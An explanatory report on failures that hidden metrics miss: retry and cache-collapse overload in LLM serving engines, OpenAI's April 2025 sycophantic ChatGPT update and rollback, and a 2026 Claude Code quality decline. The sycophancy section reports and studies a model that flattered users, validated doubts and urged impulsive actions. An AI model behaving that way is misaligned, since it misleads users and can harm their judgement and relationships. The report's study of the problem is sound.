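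*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) argues that overload is a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. In this account, each part of the system responds sensibly to trouble, but its response disturbs the other parts. For example, when clients resend requests that seem lost and a server works through its queue in order, the queue fills with retries of requests that the server has already handled. Shedding load is therefore only one remedy. Clients can also wait longer after each failed attempt, or the server can handle original requests before retries. Some metastable failures don't look like overload, including one at a gaming company in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

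### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose calls arrive at 0.6 of a server's capacity and each client tries a call up to four times. If every attempt times out, the load rises to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 times capacity. The server can't catch up, so attempts keep timing out and the load stays at that level. This can continue indefinitely without any further fault or new users.

The survey by Huang and colleagues includes a proof of when this cannot happen. A system never gets stuck if

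normal load < normal capacity / (w_L × w_C)

where w_L is the largest amplification factor that retries and similar effects can produce, and w_C is the largest factor by which overload can cut the system's own capacity. If capacity stays constant, w_C is 1. With four attempts per call, the safe limit is then a quarter of capacity. With three attempts, the default in OpenAI's library, it is a third. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe.

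Above the limit, a large enough trigger can start a self-sustaining overload. A server at 30% utilisation has 70% of its capacity spare for ordinary growth, but if its clients make four attempts at each request, that spare capacity doesn't guarantee that it will recover from a ten-minute disruption.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for a response before timing out, and they retry three times. Arrivals jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then return to 9.5. Ten minutes later the queue is still full and almost every request is still failing. At 10 requests a second, 90 waiting requests take nine seconds to clear, so once the queue is longer than 90, new requests time out and clients send them again. Without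 retries the queue would drain, because 9.5 is less than 10. Alvaro and colleagues found that cutting arrivals to 8 a second also brings a quick recovery.

### The vLLM overload experiments

Zhang and Wang ran this kind of test on a real engine, using vLLM to serve three open models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers about 400, close to the averages in a published record of real conversations. The client closed the connection after 120 seconds and retried up to three times, pausing at most three seconds before each retry.

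Each model's capacity was measured first, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was 2.78 calls a second. In the main test, calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for a pulse of 107 seconds, and then at 0.6 times capacity again for a hold of 720 seconds. The pulse leaves a backlog of (2.7 − 1) × 107, or about 182 seconds of work at full speed. During the hold, 0.4 of capacity is free, so the backlog should clear in about 455 seconds.

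For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of the hold's calls that eventually got a complete answer depended mostly on whether clients retried:

| Client retries | Engine aborts abandoned work | Hold calls answered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72–75% | after 480–540 seconds |
| No | Yes | 89–91% | after 360 seconds |
| Yes | No | 0% | not during the hold |
| Yes | Yes | 13–15% | not during the hold |

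The other two models followed the same pattern, delivering none of the hold's calls with retries on and cancellation off. With both on, they delivered 28–38%, so the range across all three models is 13–38%. Some calls failed even without retries because the engine was still clearing the backlog when they arrived.

With retries on and cancellation off, vLLM accepted work at 2.33 to 2.47 times capacity during the last ten minutes of the hold, almost exactly the calculated rate. It completed work at 95–98% of capacity, but goodput for newly arriving calls was zero because the engine was finishing answers for attempts that clients had already abandoned.

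Recovery also depended on the size of the surge. With retries on, all three models recovered from a pulse of 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds. None recovered within the hold after a pulse of 2.7 times capacity. A pulse of twice capacity left a backlog of about 107 seconds, close to the 120-second deadline, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got stuck while the other two models recovered. Zhang and Wang ran each of these combinations only once, so the exact boundary is uncertain. The results fit the idea that the danger starts when the wait approaches the clients' timeout. For clients that wait 600 seconds, that would mean a backlog of about ten minutes.

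#### Why cancellation alone did not help

Aborting abandoned work sped up recovery when clients didn't retry. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, every recorded abort reached vLLM within half a second of the client leaving, but the client sent a new attempt within three seconds, and that attempt joined the back of the queue.

The wait in the queue settled at about 120 seconds, the same as the timeout. A retry that reached the front typically had less than half a second left before it timed out. The engine started processing its prompt, the client disconnected, the engine aborted the work, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Over the last ten minutes of the hold, vLLM completed work at less than 1% of capacity. Most of the answers it delivered came after the hold ended and new calls stopped.

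In the traced runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, calls that vLLM later aborted accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it computed. About a quarter to a half of that work was already running on the GPU when the abort came, so it ran to completion anyway. Prefix caching didn't help the retries, because the engine had kept only an opening passage that all prompts shared from the previous attempt. Processing prompts in smaller pieces reduced the waste and raised delivery from about 15% to 23%, but it didn't restore service.

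vLLM's own counter of prompt tokens hid much of the problem. The counter adds a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears, so it leaves out work that vLLM aborts earlier. Over whole runs it missed between a third and a half of the prompt tokens computed. In the last four minutes of the hold, with vLLM's default settings, it missed 86–94%. Retries inflate request counts, but here the count of work done was far too low. Software that adds servers when token traffic rises could have read the busiest period as a quiet one.

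### Retry budgets, coalescing and queue caps

Zhang and Wang then compared several ways to keep retries from creating new work. With a retry budget, the proxy refuses retries once they exceed 10% of first attempts over the past minute, and each time gives the client an estimate of how long to wait. Request coalescing connects a retry to the work the engine is already doing for the same call.

Coalescing conflicts with immediate cancellation, which aborts the work a retry would connect to. When Zhang and Wang switched both on, the proxy connected no retries, vLLM aborted more than 6,000 attempts per run, and service did not recover. Deferred cancellation avoids this by waiting ten seconds after the client leaves before aborting the work, which gives the retry time to arrive.

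The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the pulse.

| Control | Service recovered | Pulse calls answered | Later calls answered within 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% | 0% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget with cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% | 83–90% |
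| Coalescing with deferred cancellation | Yes | 100% | 89% |

The retry budget saved the calls that came after the surge but hardly any from the surge itself. With coalescing, every call eventually got an answer, though nearly half of the surge calls got theirs late. Cancellation failed on its own but helped when combined with a retry budget, because the budget blocked retries that would have replaced the work vLLM had just aborted. Zhang and Wang also tested the budget and coalescing on the other two models, without cancellation, and got similar results.

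The better choice depends on who is waiting. An agent halfway through a long task may be unable to continue without the answer, so it is still useful if it arrives late. Someone who has closed a chat window gains nothing from a late answer, and the computing time would be better used on other requests.

Coalescing also takes more work to set up, because every attempt at a call has to carry the same identifier and reach the proxy that holds the earlier attempt. Zhang and Wang found that OpenAI's Python library labels retries with a count but doesn't attach such an identifier by default. The proxy also has to look for existing work before it applies the retry budget. When it applied the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, and over half of those calls still had work in progress that the retry could have joined.

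In the deferred-cancellation experiment, retries always arrived before the ten seconds were up, so the proxy never cancelled anything. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method cleans up after clients that never return.

Zhang and Wang also tried limiting the length of the queue. With a cap of 100 requests in vLLM itself, service recovered quickly, but the server answered only 41% of the pulse calls, fewer than with no control. With a cap of 100 at the proxy and cancellation on, the proxy answered 93–94% of the pulse calls when it served the newest requests first, but service didn't recover when it served them in arrival order. The newest request has the most time left before its deadline, while the oldest may belong to a client that is about to leave. Facebook's services switch to newest-first order for the same reason when a queue forms.

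Of the study's 137 runs, every one that recovered created new work more slowly than the engine could process it. The number of attempts clients sent didn't distinguish recovered runs from stuck ones. The work created per call, a form of amplification factor, is therefore a better candidate for an alarm than the number of requests.

### Cache collapse in agent serving

Agents can overload a server without sending any retries. An agent alternates between calling the model and running a tool, and each call resends the whole conversation. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, found that coding agents in public test records made a median of 42 calls per session, with conversations reaching 16,000 to 40,000 tokens. Prefix caching reduces the work of processing the resent text. For a conversation of about 21,600 tokens, they measured roughly 0.15 seconds of prompt processing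 when the earlier text was in the cache and 2 seconds when it wasn't.

The cache has to hold the conversations of all active sessions, including those waiting for a tool. If the server slows down, each session takes longer to finish, so more sessions are active at once. When they need more memory than the cache has, the engine discards conversations before their next turn and has to process them again from the start, which slows the server further.

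The number of active sessions in a steady state is

N = λ × T × (Z + R)

where λ is the number of new sessions per second, T the number of turns per session, Z the average tool time between turns, and R the average time the server takes to answer a turn. In Huang and Liu's main set-up, λ was 0.035, T was 25 and Z was 5 seconds, and the cache had room for about 18 average conversations. With 10 sessions active, the formula gives a response time of about 6.4 seconds. If each turn takes nine seconds longer, N rises to about 18 and the cache is full.

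The test used 12 pairs of 90-minute runs of Qwen3-8B on vLLM, each on a single AMD GPU. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received a five-minute burst that raised arrivals to 2.5 times normal. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst got stuck. Both runs got stuck in two pairs, and neither did in one. In the stuck runs, the share of prompt text that came from the cache fell from about 95% to 10–12% and stayed there for more than an hour after the burst.

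The stuck servers all stayed busy but completed only about half as many turns as healthy ones. In the pair that Huang and Liu examined most closely, the number of prompt tokens the stuck server had to compute rose from about 1,100 to 6,400 a second. On a chart of computed tokens, the collapse would look like a large increase in useful work.

Two comparisons link the failure to the cache. When Huang and Liu turned off prefix caching and sent a burst at a load the slower server could handle, the backlog shrank afterwards instead of growing. When they limited active sessions from the start, the bursts caused no lasting damage. After a two-minute burst, vLLM failed to recover in 4 of 10 runs, while SGLang recovered in all four of its runs. However, SGLang also failed to recover from larger bursts. The evidence from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, is weaker because some of its runs collapsed without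 a burst.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, independently found the same loop in SGLang, using one GPU for prefill and another for decode. They replayed recorded agent sessions at 3.3 a minute, then doubled the arrival rate for ten minutes. Over the following hour, goodput, which counts only sessions that finish at a reasonable speed, fell by 88%, from 138 sessions to 17. The engine still completed 80% as many calls after the surge as in the run without one, so someone watching completed calls would have seen only a modest dip.

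The usual indicators gave little warning. Before the surge, the engine used only a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and utilisation, queue length and memory use all showed ample spare capacity. The engine had this spare capacity because the cache normally removed most of the work. When the cache stopped helping, prefill work rose more than tenfold and reached the limit.

*Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026), a third study from the same month, set its pass criteria before running the tests. It covered two engines (vLLM and SGLang), two models and two types of GPU. In all 30 runs with a burst of 200 sessions within a minute, the engine was left with no cache hits until the run ended about two hours later. All 30 matching runs without a burst stayed healthy. Of the stuck runs, 23 met the full definition of a trap, which also required the backlog to grow at a minimum rate. The other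 seven did not recover either. In a separate test of burst size, 40 sessions never trapped the engine and 60 always did.

### Getting a collapsed server to recover

Servers usually respond to overload by turning away new work, but this leaves the existing sessions competing for the same cache. Huang and Liu tested whether suspending some of those sessions works better. A gateway in front of the engine paused sessions between turns, and a paused session made no further calls until there was room for it again. They let servers collapse, switched on a control at minute 20, and ran the test until minute 60.

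| Control | Runs recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Hold back new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Suspend sessions when answers are slow | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Suspend sessions above a fixed number | 7 of 7 | up to 6 minutes |
| Suspend sessions when their conversations outgrow the cache | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |

The denominators differ because not every run had collapsed by minute 20. Among the seven sets of arrivals that collapsed under every control, holding back new sessions rescued one, and each of the two limits based on cache size rescued all seven.

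The fixed limit worked here because Huang and Liu had tuned it to sessions of one length. With Qwen3-32B and more varied sessions, a fixed limit they had set under a lighter load rescued none of three runs, but measuring the length of the conversations rescued all three. The backlog still grew slowly in a longer test, because sessions arrived faster than the engine could finish them even with a working cache. Suspending sessions restores the cache, but a server too small for its traffic still needs more capacity or less work.

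People still have to wait after the control starts. On the smaller model, sessions that arrived in the next 20 minutes took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Without the control, none finished before the test ended.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues ended all the sessions from a burst at once, and response times returned to normal within two minutes. When they let those sessions finish instead, ordinary sessions kept accumulating even after the last burst session had ended. Valse and Jannesari limited the number of active sessions on nine servers that were already stuck and made the rest wait. All nine recovered without rejecting any sessions and stayed healthy after the limit was lifted. Paused sessions waited six to ten minutes on average.

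#### Why throughput is a poor guide to how far to cut

An operator may still prefer to reduce arrivals, and the natural guide to how far is the rate at which the stuck server completes sessions. Valse and Jannesari show that this rate can be too high. In a growing backlog, the server spends more of its time on sessions that have only just started. Their prompts are short and take little computation, so the server finishes sessions faster than it could with a normal mix.

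Suppose every session has an opening turn that takes one second of computing, and half of the sessions also have a closing turn that takes six. The average session needs four seconds, so without a cache the server can keep up with 0.25 sessions a second. If 0.5 sessions arrive each second, the queue keeps growing and closing turns fall behind. In the model, the server settles at 0.333 opening turns and 0.111 closing turns a second, which together take one second of computing. Half of the opening turns and all of the closing turns complete a session, so the server finishes 0.278 sessions a second. Based on that rate, an operator who cuts arrivals to 0.26 a second would expect the backlog to clear, but in the long run it grows because 0.26 is still more than 0.25.

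Valse and Jannesari tested this on real engines. They cut arrivals to 1.15 times the capacity a server has without a cache, while matching servers with no cut were completing 1.3 to 1.4 times that capacity. All three runs were still stuck 105 minutes later. Cutting arrivals to 0.85 times that capacity shrank the backlog, but so slowly that, by their model, full recovery would come almost seven hours after the cut. Stopping all arrivals for ten minutes failed in both runs, while stopping them for an hour worked in both but turned away more than 350 sessions each time.

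The error can also go the other way. When nearly all sessions ran for exactly 20 turns, stuck servers completed fewer sessions than their capacity without a cache, because hardly any session could finish until it had been through the lengthening queue 20 times. The mathematical model is a simplification, and Valse and Jannesari developed it after seeing most of their data. But they fixed its predictions before the arrival cuts and the 20-turn test, and those predictions held in both.

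### What is known about production systems

Three groups found the cache collapse independently, on two engines and on hardware from two manufacturers, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one laboratory. It is much less clear how often it happens in real services, because all of these experiments used synthetic sessions or replayed recordings, on one GPU or a cluster of at most four. None of the hardware tests spread calls over many machines or added machines when traffic rose, as large services do. Lu and colleagues did simulate several prefill machines and found that how a service distributes calls among them changes how much cache it can use.

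Production systems could be more vulnerable than the ones tested. Huang and Liu found a median of 136,000 tokens per call in records of everyday use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, more than three times the length of the longest conversations in their own tests. When conversations are longer, a cache of the same size holds fewer sessions, and each miss requires more recomputation. Retries could add to the problem, but none of these studies tested both loops together. Zhang and Wang used single calls rather than agent sessions, and the clients in the other two single-GPU studies never retried.

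Ordinary variation in traffic may be enough to start a collapse on a heavily loaded server. In two traffic records from Alibaba's model service, Lu and colleagues found that traffic in the busiest ten minutes was 16–49% above the hourly average. In their simulations, surges of 25–50% were enough to trap a server in a collapsed state if it was already close to its limit, but at half that load it took a surge of 300%. Alvaro and colleagues, several of whom work at Amazon Web Services, describe metastable failures as rare overall but common among widely reported cloud outages. None of these studies measured how often such failures occur in language-model services.

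## ChatGPT's April 2025 update, when user ratings favoured a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later because the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The fault was in the content of the answers, which server metrics don't measure. The people who tried the update before its release had liked it.

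OpenAI used people's ratings, a tempting substitute for ground truth, both to train this update and to decide whether to release it.

### How OpenAI trained the update

The update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's main account of the episode, describes how it usually trains such updates. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals assess correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

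For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose the model can answer a question in two ways, and the signals score the answers from 0 to 1:

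| | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 40% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training rewards the frank answer more when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a 20% weight, but rewards the flattering one more at 40%, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin. The switch comes at about 29%. These weights are hypothetical, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

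A particular weakness of thumbs ratings is that the person rating the answer also wrote the question and may have an idea or a piece of work at stake. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman's view that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Lambert, who also works on AI training, infers that OpenAI built a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimise.

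### What the checks showed before launch

OpenAI checks each candidate update in several ways. The last check is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their responses with those of people using the current version.

| Check | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
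| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Expert spot checks | How the model feels to staff who talk to it at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | None at this stage |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. In early 2023, OpenAI had started tracking how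 often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the share who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

The A/B test could not correct the bias in the training signal because it had the same bias. In the example above, the flattering answer scores 0.9 on thumbs ratings and the frank one scores 0.4. If training makes the model more flattering, a launch test that counts thumbs will register the change as an improvement. A larger test would make the result look more certain without removing the bias. Assigning users at random shows that the new version caused the higher approval, but not whether people approved because the answers were better or because they were more flattering.

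Flattery can raise user ratings, side-by-side preferences and return rates, so favourable results on all three provided less reassurance than three independent checks would have. Choosing the most popular of several candidate models added to the problem, as Goodhart's law would predict.

#### The testers' objections

Accounts differ on how specific the expert testers' concerns were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a specific suspicion that it could have tested before launch.

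OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. Lambert is more sympathetic to OpenAI, noting that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so relying on such impressions feels risky. A tester's unease deserves less weight if testers often object to updates that turn out to be fine, but OpenAI doesn't report how often this happens.

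A dedicated sycophancy test would have helped settle the question. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were working on related issues, but the launch process included none of that work. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including answers that fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions.

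For two days, OpenAI watched usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't report whether thumbs ratings or return rates fell after the release. The public complaints were about particular answers that anyone could read, which may explain why the same model did well in the A/B test and badly in public. A user told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it, but the praise loses its value once people compare answers and find that ChatGPT praises nearly everything. The people who complained were also self-selected and may have disliked flattery more than the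 average user does.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, though less so. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

#### Was it deliberate?

Some people in the AI industry suspected OpenAI of deliberately making ChatGPT flattering to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees and calls the flattery a training and evaluation error. He had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several companies, and found that they weren't thinking about user retention. This is compatible with the reporting that retention mattered to OpenAI's product team, because a company can choose among versions of a model partly by how many users return,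 even if the people who train them don't aim for retention.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI first admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it committed to adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improving its A/B tests, giving spot checks more weight and sometimes letting volunteers try a model early. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B results looked good. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

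OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test results, the test could miss the same sycophancy that the training missed, as the thumbs ratings did in April. The figures from real traffic are stronger evidence than the fixed test because they cover conversations that OpenAI didn't choose, though they still depend on a grader recognising sycophancy.

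Outside tests found that a later OpenAI model was still sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. Across three sets of questions with two possible answers, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The model was smaller than ChatGPT's default and the tests were different, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's progress lasted.

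OpenAI also extended its tests to related risks. In October 2025, it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had led to 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards. By 2026 it was publishing safety results even for updates to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers an update released that August, includes tests for emotional reliance and mental health but has no section on sycophancy.

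In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for the previous default model to 9.9% for one of the new models in that release. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers in online experiments, released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. The online experiments looked for bad answers, so they were better evidence of safety than the user approval that had decided the April 2025 launch. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of all traffic, and OpenAI doesn't report how many the experiments included.

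Commercial pressure to please users also continued. Some people found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Approval compared with accuracy and wellbeing

Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without instructions. All four versions did about equally well on general knowledge questions. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version still gave the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

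In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. The objective version's average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version without instructions. People also rated it less respectful and less trustworthy. The number of messages people exchanged with the AI barely differed between versions, so counting messages would not have revealed the large differences found in the accuracy test. In another experiment, 198 people revised emails with the AI's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

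Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have seemed less warm, and people may have disliked that more than its disagreement. Making the model more sycophantic than it already was didn't raise its ratings.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured users' approval of an AI and its effects on them in the same conversations. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. The sycophantic group rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower. Nobody could check who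 had been at fault in these conflicts. But the effects on judgement were larger in a companion experiment with invented conflicts, where most outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong.

The effects can last beyond one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. The group with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. The difference was small, and the time they spent with other people didn't change. In another experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood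 them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objective advice.

Time spent is an even less reliable measure of whether users benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, heavier daily use was associated with worse social and emotional outcomes. The researchers caution that this is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, from August 2025, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return but doesn't judge success by time spent, because a shorter visit often means the product worked.

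### What user preference can show

OpenAI argues for tracking return rates because people come back to something useful. Users know their own purposes better than a company does, and a chatbot that ignored their wishes for the sake of accuracy could be unpleasant and presumptuous. Feeling respected is also a benefit. Lambert raises the possibility that the withdrawn model was a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. User feedback also helped expose the April update's flattery, so discarding that feedback would have removed one of the signals that worked.

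User ratings are good evidence of an answer's quality when people can check the result, such as whether a recipe worked or a program runs, but much weaker evidence when they can't. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this difference in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but much less often when they had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings seem to reflect harm only when users have noticed it. The study could not determine how the same users would have rated a different answer.

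A bias in ratings doesn't have to carry over into the model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers neither increased nor reduced the share of answers that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions. This result is better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it means the reward model provided little protection.

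Approval ratings also leave out people who never rate the answer, such as the other party in a quarrel, and averages hide harm to small groups. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If each user rated one answer and all 70 switched from approval to disapproval, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points, less than the random variation in a test of that size.

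## AI agents that kept working while their output got worse

In March and April 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept editing files and running commands but became forgetful and repetitive. Users complained for weeks about faults that Anthropic's own tests didn't reveal, whereas a year earlier ChatGPT's users had approved of an update that some testers doubted. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April, traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

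Anthropic's growth figures did not reveal the decline in Claude Code's performance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that the company's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, more than triple its level at the end of 2025, partly because of Claude Code's popularity.

### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | What went wrong |
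|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn |
| Word limits on the agent's messages | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

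The models themselves did not change, and developers who called them directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no effect.

The first change, a deliberate trade-off, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and at high effort it occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Complaints started soon after the switch. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. A team that judged the new default by how many people kept it would have called it a success, although people often keep a default without choosing it. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort and called the change the wrong trade-off.

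The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the agent solves 70% of them. The standard error of the difference in scores between two separate runs is then about 2.9 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 points is hard to distinguish from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about 3,700 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number. Anthropic has not said how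 large its evaluations are.

### How the caching bug raised consumption

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. It resends the conversation with every request, but prefix caching normally avoids most of the repeated processing. If a user leaves for more than an hour, the conversation drops out of the cache, and the next message requires processing all of it again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, in which a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation can use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

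Anthropic's remedy was to delete old reasoning once, at the moment of return, when the cached copy had already gone. With the bug, a resumed session went as follows:

1. The user came back after more than an hour, and Claude Code deleted the old reasoning as intended.
2. The deletion setting stayed on. Every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning and discarded the rest.
3. The model could see what it had done but increasingly not why. It repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.
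4. Each deletion altered the text of the conversation, so the text no longer matched the cached copy and the server had to process it again.

If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code treated it as a new turn. Even the reasoning behind the current step then disappeared, but the agent carried on with the task.

The extra processing could be expensive. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by the developer benvanik (2026), lists cloud prices for Anthropic's Opus models of $1.50 per million tokens read from the cache and $18.75 per million written to it. At those prices, resending a conversation of 200,000 tokens costs $0.30 if all of it is cached and $3.75 if none of it is. Over 20 turns, that is $6 or $75. The real difference was probably smaller, because text before the first deletion could still match the cache, and subscribers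 have an allowance instead of paying by the token. But on a chart of tokens processed, the bug would have looked like heavier use of the product.

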